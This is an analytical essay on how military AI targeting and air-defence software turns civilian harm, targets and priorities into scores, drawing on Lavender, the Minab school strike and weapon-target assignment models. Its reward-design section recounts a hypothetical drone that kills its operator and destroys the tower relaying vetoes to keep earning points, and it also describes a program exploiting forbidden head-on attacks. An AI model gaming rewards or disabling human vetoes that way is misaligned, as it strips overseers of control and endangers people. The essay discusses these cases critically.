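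A 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 people means 3,700 people wrongly listed. That is less than 0.2% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, most of whom the system reportedly analysed. A false-alarm rate that low would be excellent in most uses of machine learning, but it still produces thousands of errors when the software rates a whole population.

The sample of 300 people was large enough for its purpose, since chance alone would shift a result of 90% by only three or four points either way. The larger problem is how the staff defined a correct result. They reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. If they used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

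The result also applied only to the cut-off then in use. When officers lower the cut-off, the software adds people it rates as less likely to be militants, and the average accuracy of the whole list can obscure this difference. If a list contained 8,000 people who each had a 95% chance of being fighters and 2,000 who each had a 70% chance, it would be 90% right overall, yet a cut-off of 0.9 would have excluded all 2,000. One of Abraham's sources said that the army treated mistakes "statistically" and that officers could go ahead without knowing whether the machine was right about a given person. But the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians applies to each attack, and an acceptable average for the list does not satisfy it.

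### Limits on expected civilian deaths

The decision to strike also depends on the risk to bystanders, who may die whether or not the target is correctly identified. Let *a* be the loss from not striking a genuine target, *b* the loss from striking a misidentified person, and *k* the loss from expected bystander deaths. Striking has the lower expected loss only when the probability that the identification is correct exceeds (*b* + *k*)/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 1 and *b* is 9, a *k* of 0.5 raises this cut-off from 0.9 to 0.95, and a *k* of 1 raises it to 1. If *k* is greater than 1, striking has the higher expected loss even when the identification is certain. Confidence in the identification, the importance of the target and the expected bystander deaths should therefore be weighed together.

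Militaries often assess civilian harm separately from target definitions, using a number. The US military estimates collateral damage in steps, starting with cautious, general assumptions about a weapon's effects and refining them only if civilians appear to be at risk. The most detailed step produces an estimate of casualties. For some campaigns, senior leaders also set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", and a commander who expected a strike to exceed it needed a higher authority's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq the value was 30, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve anything above it. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved them all. The cut-off determined who made the decision, and it does not seem to have prevented any strike that commanders formally proposed in that campaign.

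In Abraham's account of Gaza, two sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender had marked. Previously, it had authorised no civilian deaths in assassinations of low-ranking militants. For some battalion and brigade commanders, it reportedly authorised more than 100 civilian deaths per commander.

The legal test of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test sets no maximum number of deaths, and a fixed limit takes no account of the military advantage. With a limit of 20, an army could accept 19 deaths to kill a driver but would have to refuse 21 to stop a commander about to fire missiles at a city. The first strike looks plainly excessive, and the second may be lawful. A limit is a useful safeguard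 when it sends hard cases to a more senior officer and the legal test still applies to every case below it. It becomes dangerous when officers treat it as a number of deaths they are allowed to cause.

The IDF denies this and says that commanders assess the expected advantage and harm of each strike individually, "and not categorically". *NAZA's allegation of a system*, an opinion article from Israel National News, adds that an estimate of civilian deaths cannot by itself show whether a strike was lawful, and that careful armies are supposed to make such estimates. Both of the article's points are sound, but they do not answer the testimony about a standing allowance for a whole rank of people, because such an allowance would bypass the comparison the article describes. The central dispute is whether the allowance existed.

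Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises later testimony, reported in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, about the bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, which was aimed at one Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari. Intelligence staff knew that Biari was underground but not which building he was under, so the air force brought down several occupied buildings. The decision went to the chief of staff because of the expected toll. According to one veteran involved, the military calculated that about 100 people would be killed or wounded, and later came to think that about 250 had died. The procedure for referring the decision upwards worked as designed, but the strike went ahead on an estimate that was far too low.

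In September 2026, an interviewee in the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, said there was once an approval for 500 civilian deaths. *IDF denies claim in new 'NAZA' documentary that it planned Gaza strike* (Fabian, 2026) reports the military's reply that it never planned, approved or carried out a strike with an expected toll anywhere near that. One anonymous recollection and a flat denial are not enough to settle the figure. The interviewee also said that nobody checked how many people such strikes had killed. If so, the army had no way to learn whether its estimates were accurate.

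The quality of those estimates limits what any rule can achieve. Abraham reports that automated software miscounted the non-combatants in households, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. If an estimate is half the true number, a limit of 20 civilian deaths permits up to 40.

A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike also does not limit the total for a campaign. A thousand strikes, each expected to kill 15 civilians, would all pass a limit of 20, but together they would be expected to kill 15,000. This is central to Ben Daniel's argument that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, defensible decisions. The arithmetic supports that concern, but Ben Daniel's further claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI is harder to establish. The army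 reported attacking 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. But it had also widened its definition of a target and loosened its limits, so the number of targets alone cannot show how much of the increase was due to the software.

### How far experts agree about proportionality

Expert judgement is one possible alternative to a crude numerical limit. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), published in the European Journal of International Law, tested how reliable that judgement is. Daniel Statman, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, explained the motive to CFHU, a Canadian charity that supports the Hebrew University. He said that everyone recognises an army's deliberate killing of civilians as murder, but that it is hard to weigh the value of attacking a legitimate target against civilian deaths that the army foresees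 but does not intend.

*Unreliable Protection* reports an experiment with legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries, and laypeople. The dilemmas concerned how many civilians an attack on a legitimate target may kill as a side effect. The study judged reliability by whether experts gave similar answers to the same case, changed their answers when relevant facts changed, and resisted bias.

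The experts and officers responded well to relevant facts, unlike the laypeople, but neither the experts nor the officers reached reasonable agreement with one another. *Unreliable Protection* concludes that this casts doubt on the protection civilians receive even when armies try to obey the rule.

Answering a hypothetical dilemma is different from deciding on a real strike with staff, lawyers and fresh intelligence. In a real decision, discussion might narrow the disagreement, or the most senior person's view might prevail. Experts who disagree about the exact number may still agree on extreme cases, such as 300 civilian deaths to kill a driver. So the finding makes the rule a poor source of exact values, but it doesn't make the rule meaningless.

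The result suggests that experts agree more about which facts matter than about where the limit lies. A model fitted to their answers could learn that a more important target justifies more risk, but the limit it learned would depend on which experts the engineers had asked. Averaging the answers would not solve this. If half a panel would accept 5 civilian deaths to destroy a particular headquarters and half would accept 50, the average of 27.5 would represent nobody's judgement.

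A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether the experts can give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character. This may help to train commanders, but it doesn't give engineers a value to enter into an AI system.

Investigators also cannot derive the right limit on civilian deaths from the number of people who died. Broude and Levy (2019) explain that the law requires investigators to consider only the information available when the commander decided. A terrible result therefore does not prove that the decision was unlawful. An army can still compare expected deaths with actual deaths across many strikes. This would show whether its estimates were consistently too low, though not where the limit should lie.

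### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156, including 120 children.

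Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the newspaper how the school became a target. It stood on land that had been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the strikes recommended for the first day.

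The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) stresses that the available reporting does not establish that a machine chose the school on its own. People at several stages could have caught the error, and officials blamed a series of missed opportunities. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which cut the time for finalising targets. Staff used to spend hours preparing target lists and checking them against the operation's objectives, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

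Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and it is unclear whether a reviewer would have warned against the strike.

The Los Angeles Times also reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. That may well be correct under the contracts, but a check goes undone if the supplier leaves it to the customer and the customer's staff expect the software to do it.

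After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Palantir could have built such a check earlier if the Pentagon had asked for one, though the check might not have caught this error.

A better cut-off would not have helped, because a score reflects only the data the software receives. Suppose that 99% of sites listed as Revolutionary Guard facilities really are military. A perfectly calibrated system given only the listing would score each of them 0.99, including the school. Among 1,000 such targets, about ten would be mistakes, and the scores could not distinguish them from the rest. The school would pass a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95, and a cut-off above 0.99 would exclude it only by also excluding every genuine base with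 the same kind of record.

New information can exclude a site that the cut-off alone would let through. Suppose that painted play areas are 50 times as common at schools as at bases. Seeing one at the site would lower the odds that it is military from 99:1 to 99:50. The probability would fall from 0.99 to about 0.66, below a cut-off of 0.9. These figures are invented, but the observation existed, in a system that did not feed the targeting database.

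A limit on the age of the evidence would address this more directly. The U.S. Army's target selection standards already specify how recent a report must be before anyone acts on it. Software could exclude from its nominations any fixed site that nobody had observed within a set period, or that an analyst had queried without receiving an answer. The period would have to run from the date of the observation, not the date of the database entry, because saving the file again could make a ten-year-old mistake look current. Someone would also have to set the period, accept that some real targets would drop off the list, and resist pressure to waive the rule on the first day of a war.

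The Pentagon's inquiry could clarify much of this, but according to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026. The investigation began in March, and officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. For now, the explanation of what went wrong comes largely from anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer an account that spreads the blame across many small failures.

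In September, United Nations investigators reached a harsher conclusion, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. That standard concerns the effort people made to check, which a confidence score does not measure.

Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing tasks. Lewis thinks the choice between human and machine matters less than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. He also said that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

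## Weighing several values in one score

The rule for deciding on a strike works only if someone has expressed missed targets, mistaken killings and bystander deaths in the same unit. Most military decisions also involve other aims, such as sparing the force's own troops, saving ammunition and protecting several places at once. To combine these aims in one score, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

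DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, proposed a way to divide this work between people and machines. The three US Air Force officers break a choice into four steps: list the alternatives, define the possible results of each, estimate how likely each result is, and decide how much it is worth. Machines would do most of the first three steps, but only commanders would do the fourth, much as Goldfarb and Lindsay leave judgement to people. The software would then pick the alternative with the highest expected value.

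In their example, a pilot hunting a surface-to-air missile site can attack from long range, which is safer, or from close in, which is more likely to succeed. Suppose the close attack destroys the site with probability 0.9 and kills the pilot with probability 0.1, while the long-range attack has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.02. If the site is worth *m* and the loss of the pilot and aircraft counts as *l*, the close attack is better when 0.3*m* exceeds 0.08*l*. The commander therefore has to decide whether the site is worth more than about 0.27 times as much as the pilot and aircraft.

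The second step also contains a value judgement, so the division is less clean than it looks. DeWees and colleagues list four possible results for the pilot, who either destroys or misses the site and either survives or dies. The pilot weighs bystanders' lives only at the fourth step. If a machine drew up that list of results, the commander would have nowhere to enter a value for bystanders.

### Points for carriers and fighters

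As an example of what a commander might enter, DeWees and colleagues give 1,000 points for destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 for losing a fighter jet. Sinking one carrier without loss scores 1,000, and so does sinking two carriers and losing two fighters (2,000 − 1,000). A commander with these values should be indifferent between the two outcomes. If she strongly prefers one, she should change the points, because otherwise the software will act on values she does not hold.

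Sinking ten carriers and losing eighteen fighters also scores 1,000 (10,000 − 9,000). Few commanders would treat that as equal to sinking one carrier with no losses. Ten carriers might be the enemy's whole fleet, while losing eighteen fighters might leave the force's own ships without air cover. Changing the points cannot fix this. To match a commander who is indifferent between the first two results, the points must value a carrier at exactly two fighters, and the third result then scores the same as the others.

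The trouble comes from linear scoring, which assumes that losing the eighteenth fighter matters as much as losing the first, and that is itself a judgement about war. A designer could instead deduct 500 points for each of the first ten fighters lost and 1,500 for each one after that. The result with two lost fighters would keep its score, and the result with eighteen would fall from 1,000 to −7,000. But the commander would then have to say at how many losses the penalty rises and by how much, and each such refinement adds another number that somebody has to defend.

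Someone also has to choose which results to score. *A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare* (Papayiannis, 2022) models how much of a force to commit to a battle and lists several criteria a commander could use, including the final balance between the two sides, the force's own casualties and the value of its remaining reserves. These criteria can favor different plans. If two forces of 100 meet, one plan might leave the commander with 80 against the enemy's 20, and another with 90 against 50. The first plan gives the better final balance, but the second has half the casualties on the commander's side.

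### A port, a town and two interceptors

Operations researchers have studied such trade-offs since the 1950s in the weapon-target assignment problem, which asks how to share a limited stock of weapons among targets. In the defensive version, the targets are missiles heading for places that the force wants to protect. Let *V*ⱼ be the value of place *j*, *p* the chance that one interceptor stops a missile, and *x*ⱼ the number of interceptors assigned to the missile heading for that place. If each interceptor succeeds or fails independently, the missile gets past all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*x*ⱼ. The planner chooses the numbers *x*ⱼ, within the available stock, to minimise the expected loss:

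Σ *V*ⱼ(1 − *p*)^*x*ⱼ

*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) gives a model for defending infrastructure whose simplest case has one attacker per site.

Suppose one missile is heading for a port worth 10 and another for a nearby town. The defenders have two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success.

| Assignment | Expected loss if the town is worth *V* | Town worth 6 | Town worth 2 |
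|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor each | 3 + 0.3*V* | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Both for the port | 0.9 + *V* | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Both for the town | 10 + 0.09*V* | 10.5 | 10.2 |

If the town is worth 6, the best plan is to assign one interceptor to each missile. If it is worth 2, the best plan is to use both interceptors to defend the port, leaving the town undefended. The best plan changes when the town is worth 3, or 0.3 of the port's value.

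That fraction is 1 − *p*, because a second interceptor at the port helps only when the first one misses. With a success rate of 0.9, the town would lose its interceptor only if it was worth less than a tenth as much as the port, but with a success rate of 0.5, it would lose it if it was worth less than half as much. An engineer who lowers the estimate of *p* can therefore leave the town undefended even though nobody has changed the town's value.

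Defenders now face shortages that force such choices. Hindustan Times' *What happens when the West runs out of interceptor missiles* reports that Ukraine claimed to have stopped about 70% of Russian ballistic missiles in March 2026, and that the rate had fallen to 20% by July as its Patriot interceptors ran out. Defenders typically fire at least two interceptors at each missile. If every missile in March had met exactly two, a 70% rate would mean that each interceptor had about a 0.45 chance of success. The town would then get an interceptor only if it were worth at least about 0.55 as much as the port. If defenders always fire in pairs, even when only two interceptors are left, the expected loss with the town worth 6 rises from 4.8 to at least 6.9.

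Planners can add the cost of the weapons to the same score. Norkin does this, and so does *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), which takes each target's "strategic value" as given. Suppose the defenders have a third interceptor and the town is worth 2. Sending the interceptor to the town reduces the expected loss by 1.4. If a planner values a saved interceptor at 1.5 because another raid may come tomorrow, saving it is worth more than that reduction, so it stays in its launcher and the town again has no defence.

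### Who supplies the values

In US practice, the joint force commander's staff first values assets such as ports and towns by ranking the most important ones on a critical asset list for each phase of a campaign. The staff considers proposals from the army, navy and air components, and judges how critical each asset is to the mission, how vulnerable it is and how likely the enemy is to attack it. There are rarely enough defences for everything on the list, so the area air defence commander works out which assets the force can cover. The joint force commander then approves the result, called the defended asset list. US Air Force doctrine describes how the area air defence commander uses these lists to assign missions to Patriot batteries.

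A town may also enter the priority list as a "geopolitical asset". An older US Army air defence manual uses this term for non-military places that American, allied or host-nation civil authorities nominate for protection, and which may matter for political, religious, ethnic or historical reasons. Because protecting them may not directly help military operations, the manual says that officials must merge them into the list "at the highest levels". The ranking also changes during a campaign. In one US planning example, population centres come third in two phases and fifth in another.

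However, the formula needs numbers, so somebody has to convert the ranking into points. "Port first, town second" is consistent with the town being worth either 6 points or 2, and those values lead to opposite plans. If a programmer gives first place 10 points and second place 9, each site gets an interceptor. If the points fall by three-quarters with each place, the town gets 2.5 points and loses its interceptor. The commander may have approved the ranking without seeing this conversion, which decides whether the town is defended.

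DeWees and colleagues argue that ethical responsibility stays with a decision-maker as long as someone can trace the trade-offs to that person. For the argument to hold here, the commander would have to approve the numbers as well as the order, and preferably see which places those numbers leave uncovered.

### Attempts to avoid stating values

For cases where the relative value of sites is hard to estimate, Norkin offers a version that maximises the probability of stopping every attacker. Assigning one interceptor to each missile gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while sending both to the port gives zero because the missile heading for the town is certain to arrive. This version therefore assigns an interceptor to the town without requiring anyone to estimate the town's relative value.

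But this formula has values built in. It gives a port and a town equal weight, and it scores a raid that hits one site the same as a raid that hits them all. If three missiles approach and the defenders have only two interceptors, every plan scores zero, so the formula cannot be used to rank the plans when interceptors are too few.

Another approach scores each aim separately. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) treats surviving targets and spent weapons as two objectives. An algorithm of this kind looks for plans that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on the other. The commander can then compare actual plans instead of setting abstract weights, but must still choose among them. The paper's objective for surviving targets also leaves out target values, so each target counts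 the same.

Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, regard hand-set weights as brittle because weights tuned for one scenario may fail in the next. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* describes their simulation, in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, matched interceptors to incoming missiles using distances, speeds and threat levels. The interceptors stopped every missile, with no predefined weights in the assignment. Conventional algorithms did about as well.

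The sample prompt still contains values. It lists priorities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three defended sites and includes an instruction to prioritise the important ones, but it does not specify how much distance or time a higher priority is worth. The model had to weigh these in some way that nobody wrote down. The simulation could not show how, because there were ten interceptors for ten missiles and no site had to be left undefended. A tester could learn more by giving the model only two interceptors to defend the port and the town, raising the town's priority in small steps, and recording the priority at which the second interceptor moves to the town.

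### Weights and constraints

DeWees and colleagues expect written trade-offs to reflect a leader's values better than even the most carefully drafted rules of engagement, because subordinates and machines could apply them in situations the leader never discussed. This is an advantage over a list of prohibitions, which doesn't help an officer choose between two permitted plans. But even a heavy weight is a poor substitute for a prohibition, especially when the facts are uncertain. Suppose a designer gives the destruction of a hospital a penalty of one million points. A site with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a hospital then carries an expected penalty of only 100 points, which the 1,000 points for a carrier would outweigh.

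A constraint blocks that trade, but it also needs a number. No sensor can rule out a hospital with complete certainty, so a literal ban on any strike that might hit one would stop all bombing. The software instead needs a rule something like "never strike if the chance that this is a hospital exceeds 1 in 10,000", and someone has to choose the figure. When the chance is below that figure, the constraint has no effect and the decision depends on the weights, so the system still needs a penalty for hitting a hospital.

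Constraints can also protect outcomes that commanders want. Norkin adds minimum probabilities of success for targets that a force must be almost certain to stop. A commander could likewise require at least a 0.7 chance of saving the town. One interceptor would then have to defend the town, whatever its value. If the town is worth 2, this raises the expected loss from 2.9 to 3.6, measured in the commander's own units. Software can report this increase before anyone approves the rule.

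Guarantees can conflict. A 0.9 chance of saving each site would take two interceptors per missile, four in all. With only two interceptors, no plan meets both requirements, and the software can return an error or relax one of them. Unless the commander has said which guarantee to relax first, the programmer will have made that choice too, by setting the default.

### How software exploits a reward

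Hitch's convoys scored best when they never left harbour, which shows that a bad score can favour useless behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the rewards designers add to help the software learn increase this danger. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a reward defines the task and can also leave "bread crumbs" that help the software learn. These bread crumbs matter in air combat, where a single win or loss at the end of a long fight gives the software little to learn from.

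Extra points meant to guide a system toward a goal can teach it the wrong behavior. Suppose a designer gives a simulated fighter 100 points for shooting down its opponent and, as a hint about how to win, 1 point for every second it spends behind the opponent's tail. Because both count toward the same score, the highest-scoring policy is to follow for as long as the fuel allows and fire at the last moment. In a real battle, that delay would give other enemy aircraft time to arrive.

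A score can also leave out rules that pilots take for granted. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The program had exact information about its opponent's position and relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft may collide. The contest allowed these attacks, and a simulated collision killed nobody. The result was strong evidence that the program could fight well under those conditions, but weak evidence about how to fly with people on board.

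DARPA later moved the work into real aircraft, and in 2023 AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never needed to. Safety limits were now part of the task, and meeting them took a great deal of engineering. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights.

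The most famous military example of an exploited reward is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes vetoed strikes. When its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes. News reports presented this as a simulation the Air Force had run. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and was describing a "thought experiment", and the Air Force denied running one.

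The story is still a fair illustration of how a badly built reward could lead to such behaviour, but it is not evidence that this happened. Trial-and-error training could produce this behaviour only if someone built a simulator in which the drone could attack its own operator and gain points by doing so. The trainers in the story also choose a weak remedy by adding a penalty for each bad trick, the kind of patching that Hitch warned about. Requiring a positive approval for every strike would work better, because silence would then count as a refusal and the drone would gain nothing by destroying the tower.

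### Tasks that no reward can express

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation, the action taken and sometimes the situation that follows, not on earlier history. Abel and colleagues proved that, however careful the designer, some tasks have no Markov reward that makes all the acceptable behaviours, and only those, score highest. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always keeps to the same one. In another, an agent has two actions available and must take a different one in each of two places.

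A military task can have the same structure. A commander wants to destroy either one of two bridges to slow an enemy column, and leave the other standing so that civilians can escape. A drone visits the first bridge and then the second, and its software records only which bridge it has reached. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the extra reward for destroying each bridge instead of sparing it. Both must be positive, or else sparing both bridges would score at least as well as one of the acceptable plans. But then destroying both bridges adds *d*₁ + *d*₂ to the score, which is more than destroying either one alone, so no choice of rewards ranks both acceptable plans above the two unacceptable ones.

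The remedy is to have the software record whether the first bridge is still standing, and to reward destroying the second only if it is. The same applies to any rule that depends on past events. Software cannot learn to give a warning before firing if the reward ignores whether it gave one, or to stay within a limit on civilian deaths for a whole campaign if the reward ignores how many civilians have already died. Adjusting the weights will not fix this, because the software is not recording the necessary information.

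Abel and colleagues also showed that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. A reward that passes testing over one stretch of coast may therefore fail over another, even if the commander wants the same thing in both places.

They give efficient procedures that either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists. They tried one procedure on random tasks in tiny environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks could not be expressed by any reward. Because the tasks were random, this is weak evidence of how often officers would meet the problem. The procedures also need a full description of the environment and of the acceptable behaviour, which nobody can write down for a battle. They suit small parts of a system, such as the rule for two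 bridges. For the rest, researchers have developed other ways to specify a task, including logical formulas about the order of events and people's preferences between whole sequences of actions.

### Whether lives and military gains share a scale

All these methods assume that the things at stake can be measured on one scale, at least in principle. Many people reject this assumption for human lives and military advantage. They hold that the two are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. This objection is stronger than saying that the right number is hard to find, because it implies that there is no such number.

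Philosophers such as Joseph Raz have supported this idea with a test that uses small improvements. Suppose a commander can destroy a radar in a strike that will probably kill three civilians, or leave it and expose her own pilots to more danger. After careful thought, she can't rank the two options. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one would make it the better option. Now suppose the strike would also destroy a spare generator. If she still can't rank the options, the original two were not equal. But any two numbers are either equal or one is greater, so no score can represent her view.

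A defender of scoring can reply that commanders have to trade lives against military objectives anyway, even if they never write down a figure. DeWees and colleagues write that a trade-off "puts a price on life" and also on a military objective. They imagine a commander telling a pilot that there is a 12% chance of not surviving, but that the target is worth the risk. Even if success is certain, sending the pilot implies that the target is worth at least 12% of what the commander would give up to keep the pilot alive.

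A single decision puts a limit on the exchange rate between civilian deaths and military gain, but people can make such decisions without having a stable rate. If a commander accepts five expected civilian deaths to destroy a launcher and refuses twenty, her limit lies somewhere in between. If she refuses three the next day for an identical launcher, no single rate fits both days.

The better argument for a common scale is that inconsistency leads to avoidable deaths. Suppose one unit accepts ten expected civilian deaths to destroy a launcher, while another refuses a strike on a similar launcher with two expected deaths. If headquarters called off the first strike and ordered the second, the force would destroy the same number of launchers with eight fewer expected deaths. Even someone who thinks there is no correct rate for weighing civilian deaths against military gains has reason to want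 that change.

Even if a commander would accept five deaths in one terrible case, it doesn't follow that software should make the same trade-off at every opportunity, which could mean hundreds of times. A fixed rate also hides the cases where the commander would have hesitated.

Designers can keep some of that hesitation by asking for a range instead of one value. If the commander says the town is worth between 4 and 8, every value in the range gives each site one interceptor, and the software can act. If she says between 2 and 6, the range includes the switch point at 3, and the software should refer the choice to a person. A ballistic missile may leave too little time for that, so someone still has to decide in advance what the interceptors will do if nobody answers.

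## Drawing criteria out of people who cannot state them

A commander who values the town at between 4 and 8 has put numbers on a priority, which most people find very hard to do. Elicitation means drawing out a person's priorities, through questions, choices or observed behaviour, so that someone can write them down as numbers or rules. It is difficult because experienced officers do not seem to carry a table of values in their heads.

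*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives three reasons why people struggle to write a reward formula. People can often tell which of two results is better but not by how much. The formula needs a value for every action in every situation, so even a small problem with ten situations and five actions needs fifty values. And people confuse the value of a result in itself with the value of what it makes possible. An officer might give a bridge 50 points because it opens the road to a town, and give the town 100. Software that captures both scores 150, although the bridge was only worth taking to reach the town.

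Criteria are even harder to draw out for rare and terrible decisions. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sunrise Hospital in Las Vegas, which received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds after the mass shooting of October 2017. A small team had to decide whom to treat first, with few resources and no good guidance. Earlier research by some of the same authors found that experts facing such decisions differ in how they assess the situation, what they choose and when they act. A doctor who has never faced such a choice may have no value to report when an engineer asks for one.

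### Scores, choices, records and orders

The simplest method is direct scoring. An officer assigns a number to each possible result on a list, as with the points for carriers and fighters, and the software can use those numbers immediately. But people will supply a number even when they have no settled view, and nothing in the formula distinguishes those guesses from firm judgments. Direct scoring works best when the list is short and the unit is familiar, such as hours of delay or rounds of ammunition.

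Asking a commander to choose between hypothetical results demands less of him. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the town is worth at least 3 when the port is worth 10. She can ask him to choose between losing the town for certain and taking a 30% chance of losing the port. If he would rather gamble with the port, the town is worth more than 3 to him. Decision analysts call this a standard gamble. Each answer only sets a limit on a weight, so the analyst needs several to learn much. The method fails when the answers contradict each other, because no set of weights fits them all. A commander may also choose differently at a desk than under fire.

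A third approach uses records of what officers did instead of asking them questions. Inverse reinforcement learning takes in situations and actions, and produces a reward formula under which those actions would have been the best. Many formulas fit any given record. Even a formula that gives every result zero points fits every record, because it makes all actions equally good. The analyst therefore has to add assumptions to choose between formulas. Analysts usually assume that the officer acted optimally, but the British experiments with commanders suggested that this is doubtful where the aims of a mission and a campaign conflict. Recorded actions reflect circumstances as well as values. An officer who sent both interceptors to the port may have cared little about the town, or may have had no launcher within reach of it. A strike that an officer decided never to propose may leave no record.

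Armies already write down their priorities in the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when their orders don't cover a situation. A programmer or a language model can translate this statement into goals and constraints for a machine. For example, "Delay the column until the civilians are out, and keep a way across the river" could become a goal (the column does not reach the river before the evacuation ends) and a constraint (at least one bridge stays up). But the statement doesn't specify how many soldiers to risk for another hour of delay, or what to do if the evacuation takes three days. A subordinate fills such gaps from training and from knowing the commander. The translator fills them too, and the commander may never see how. One check is to run the translated version on a few difficult cases and ask the commander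 whether the resulting plans are what she meant.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has developed Assured Intent Messaging, a common format for orders that lets equipment from different makers exchange clear instructions over poor connections. Dstl reports that in a trial in Texas in March 2026, the standard let one operator control sensors, uncrewed vehicles and ground-launched missiles at once. It could presumably carry a priority as well, but somebody would have to decide on the priority first.

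### Planning before the weights are known

Regan and Boutilier start from the observation that a good plan often needs only a rough idea of the weights. Their method begins with a range for each unknown value. For any plan, the regret under one set of weights is the value lost by not having chosen the best plan for those weights:

regret(plan, weights) = value of the best plan under those weights − value of this plan under those weights.

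The software finds each plan's largest regret across all the weights still possible, and picks the plan where it is smallest. This is called minimax regret.

In the example of the port and the town, there are two interceptors for two missiles, and the commander has said only that the town is worth between 2 and 6.

| Plan | Regret if the town is worth 2 | Regret if the town is worth 6 | Worst regret |
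|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor each | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Both for the port | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Both for the town | 7.3 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

With no further information, the software would assign one interceptor to each missile, and the commander could lose at most 0.7 by accepting that plan. If 0.7 is too much, the analyst asks whether the town is worth at least 4, the midpoint of the range. If the answer is yes, the range narrows to 4 to 6, where one interceptor per missile is always best, and the questions can stop. If it is no, the range narrows to 2 to 4, where the two leading plans both have a worst regret of 0.7, so the analyst asks about the new midpoint, 3. The best plan changes at 3, so either answer settles the choice, even though the analyst still has only a rough idea of the town's value.

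Much of the earlier work used a more cautious rule called maximin, which picks the plan with the best result in the worst case. The two rules can lead to different plans. If the town is worth between 2 and 3.5, the worst case for either plan is 3.5. The expected loss is then 4.05 with one interceptor at each site and 4.4 with both at the port, so the maximin choice is to split them. The minimax regret choice is to put both at the port, because that plan is at most 0.35 worse than the best one, while splitting them can be 0.7 worse.

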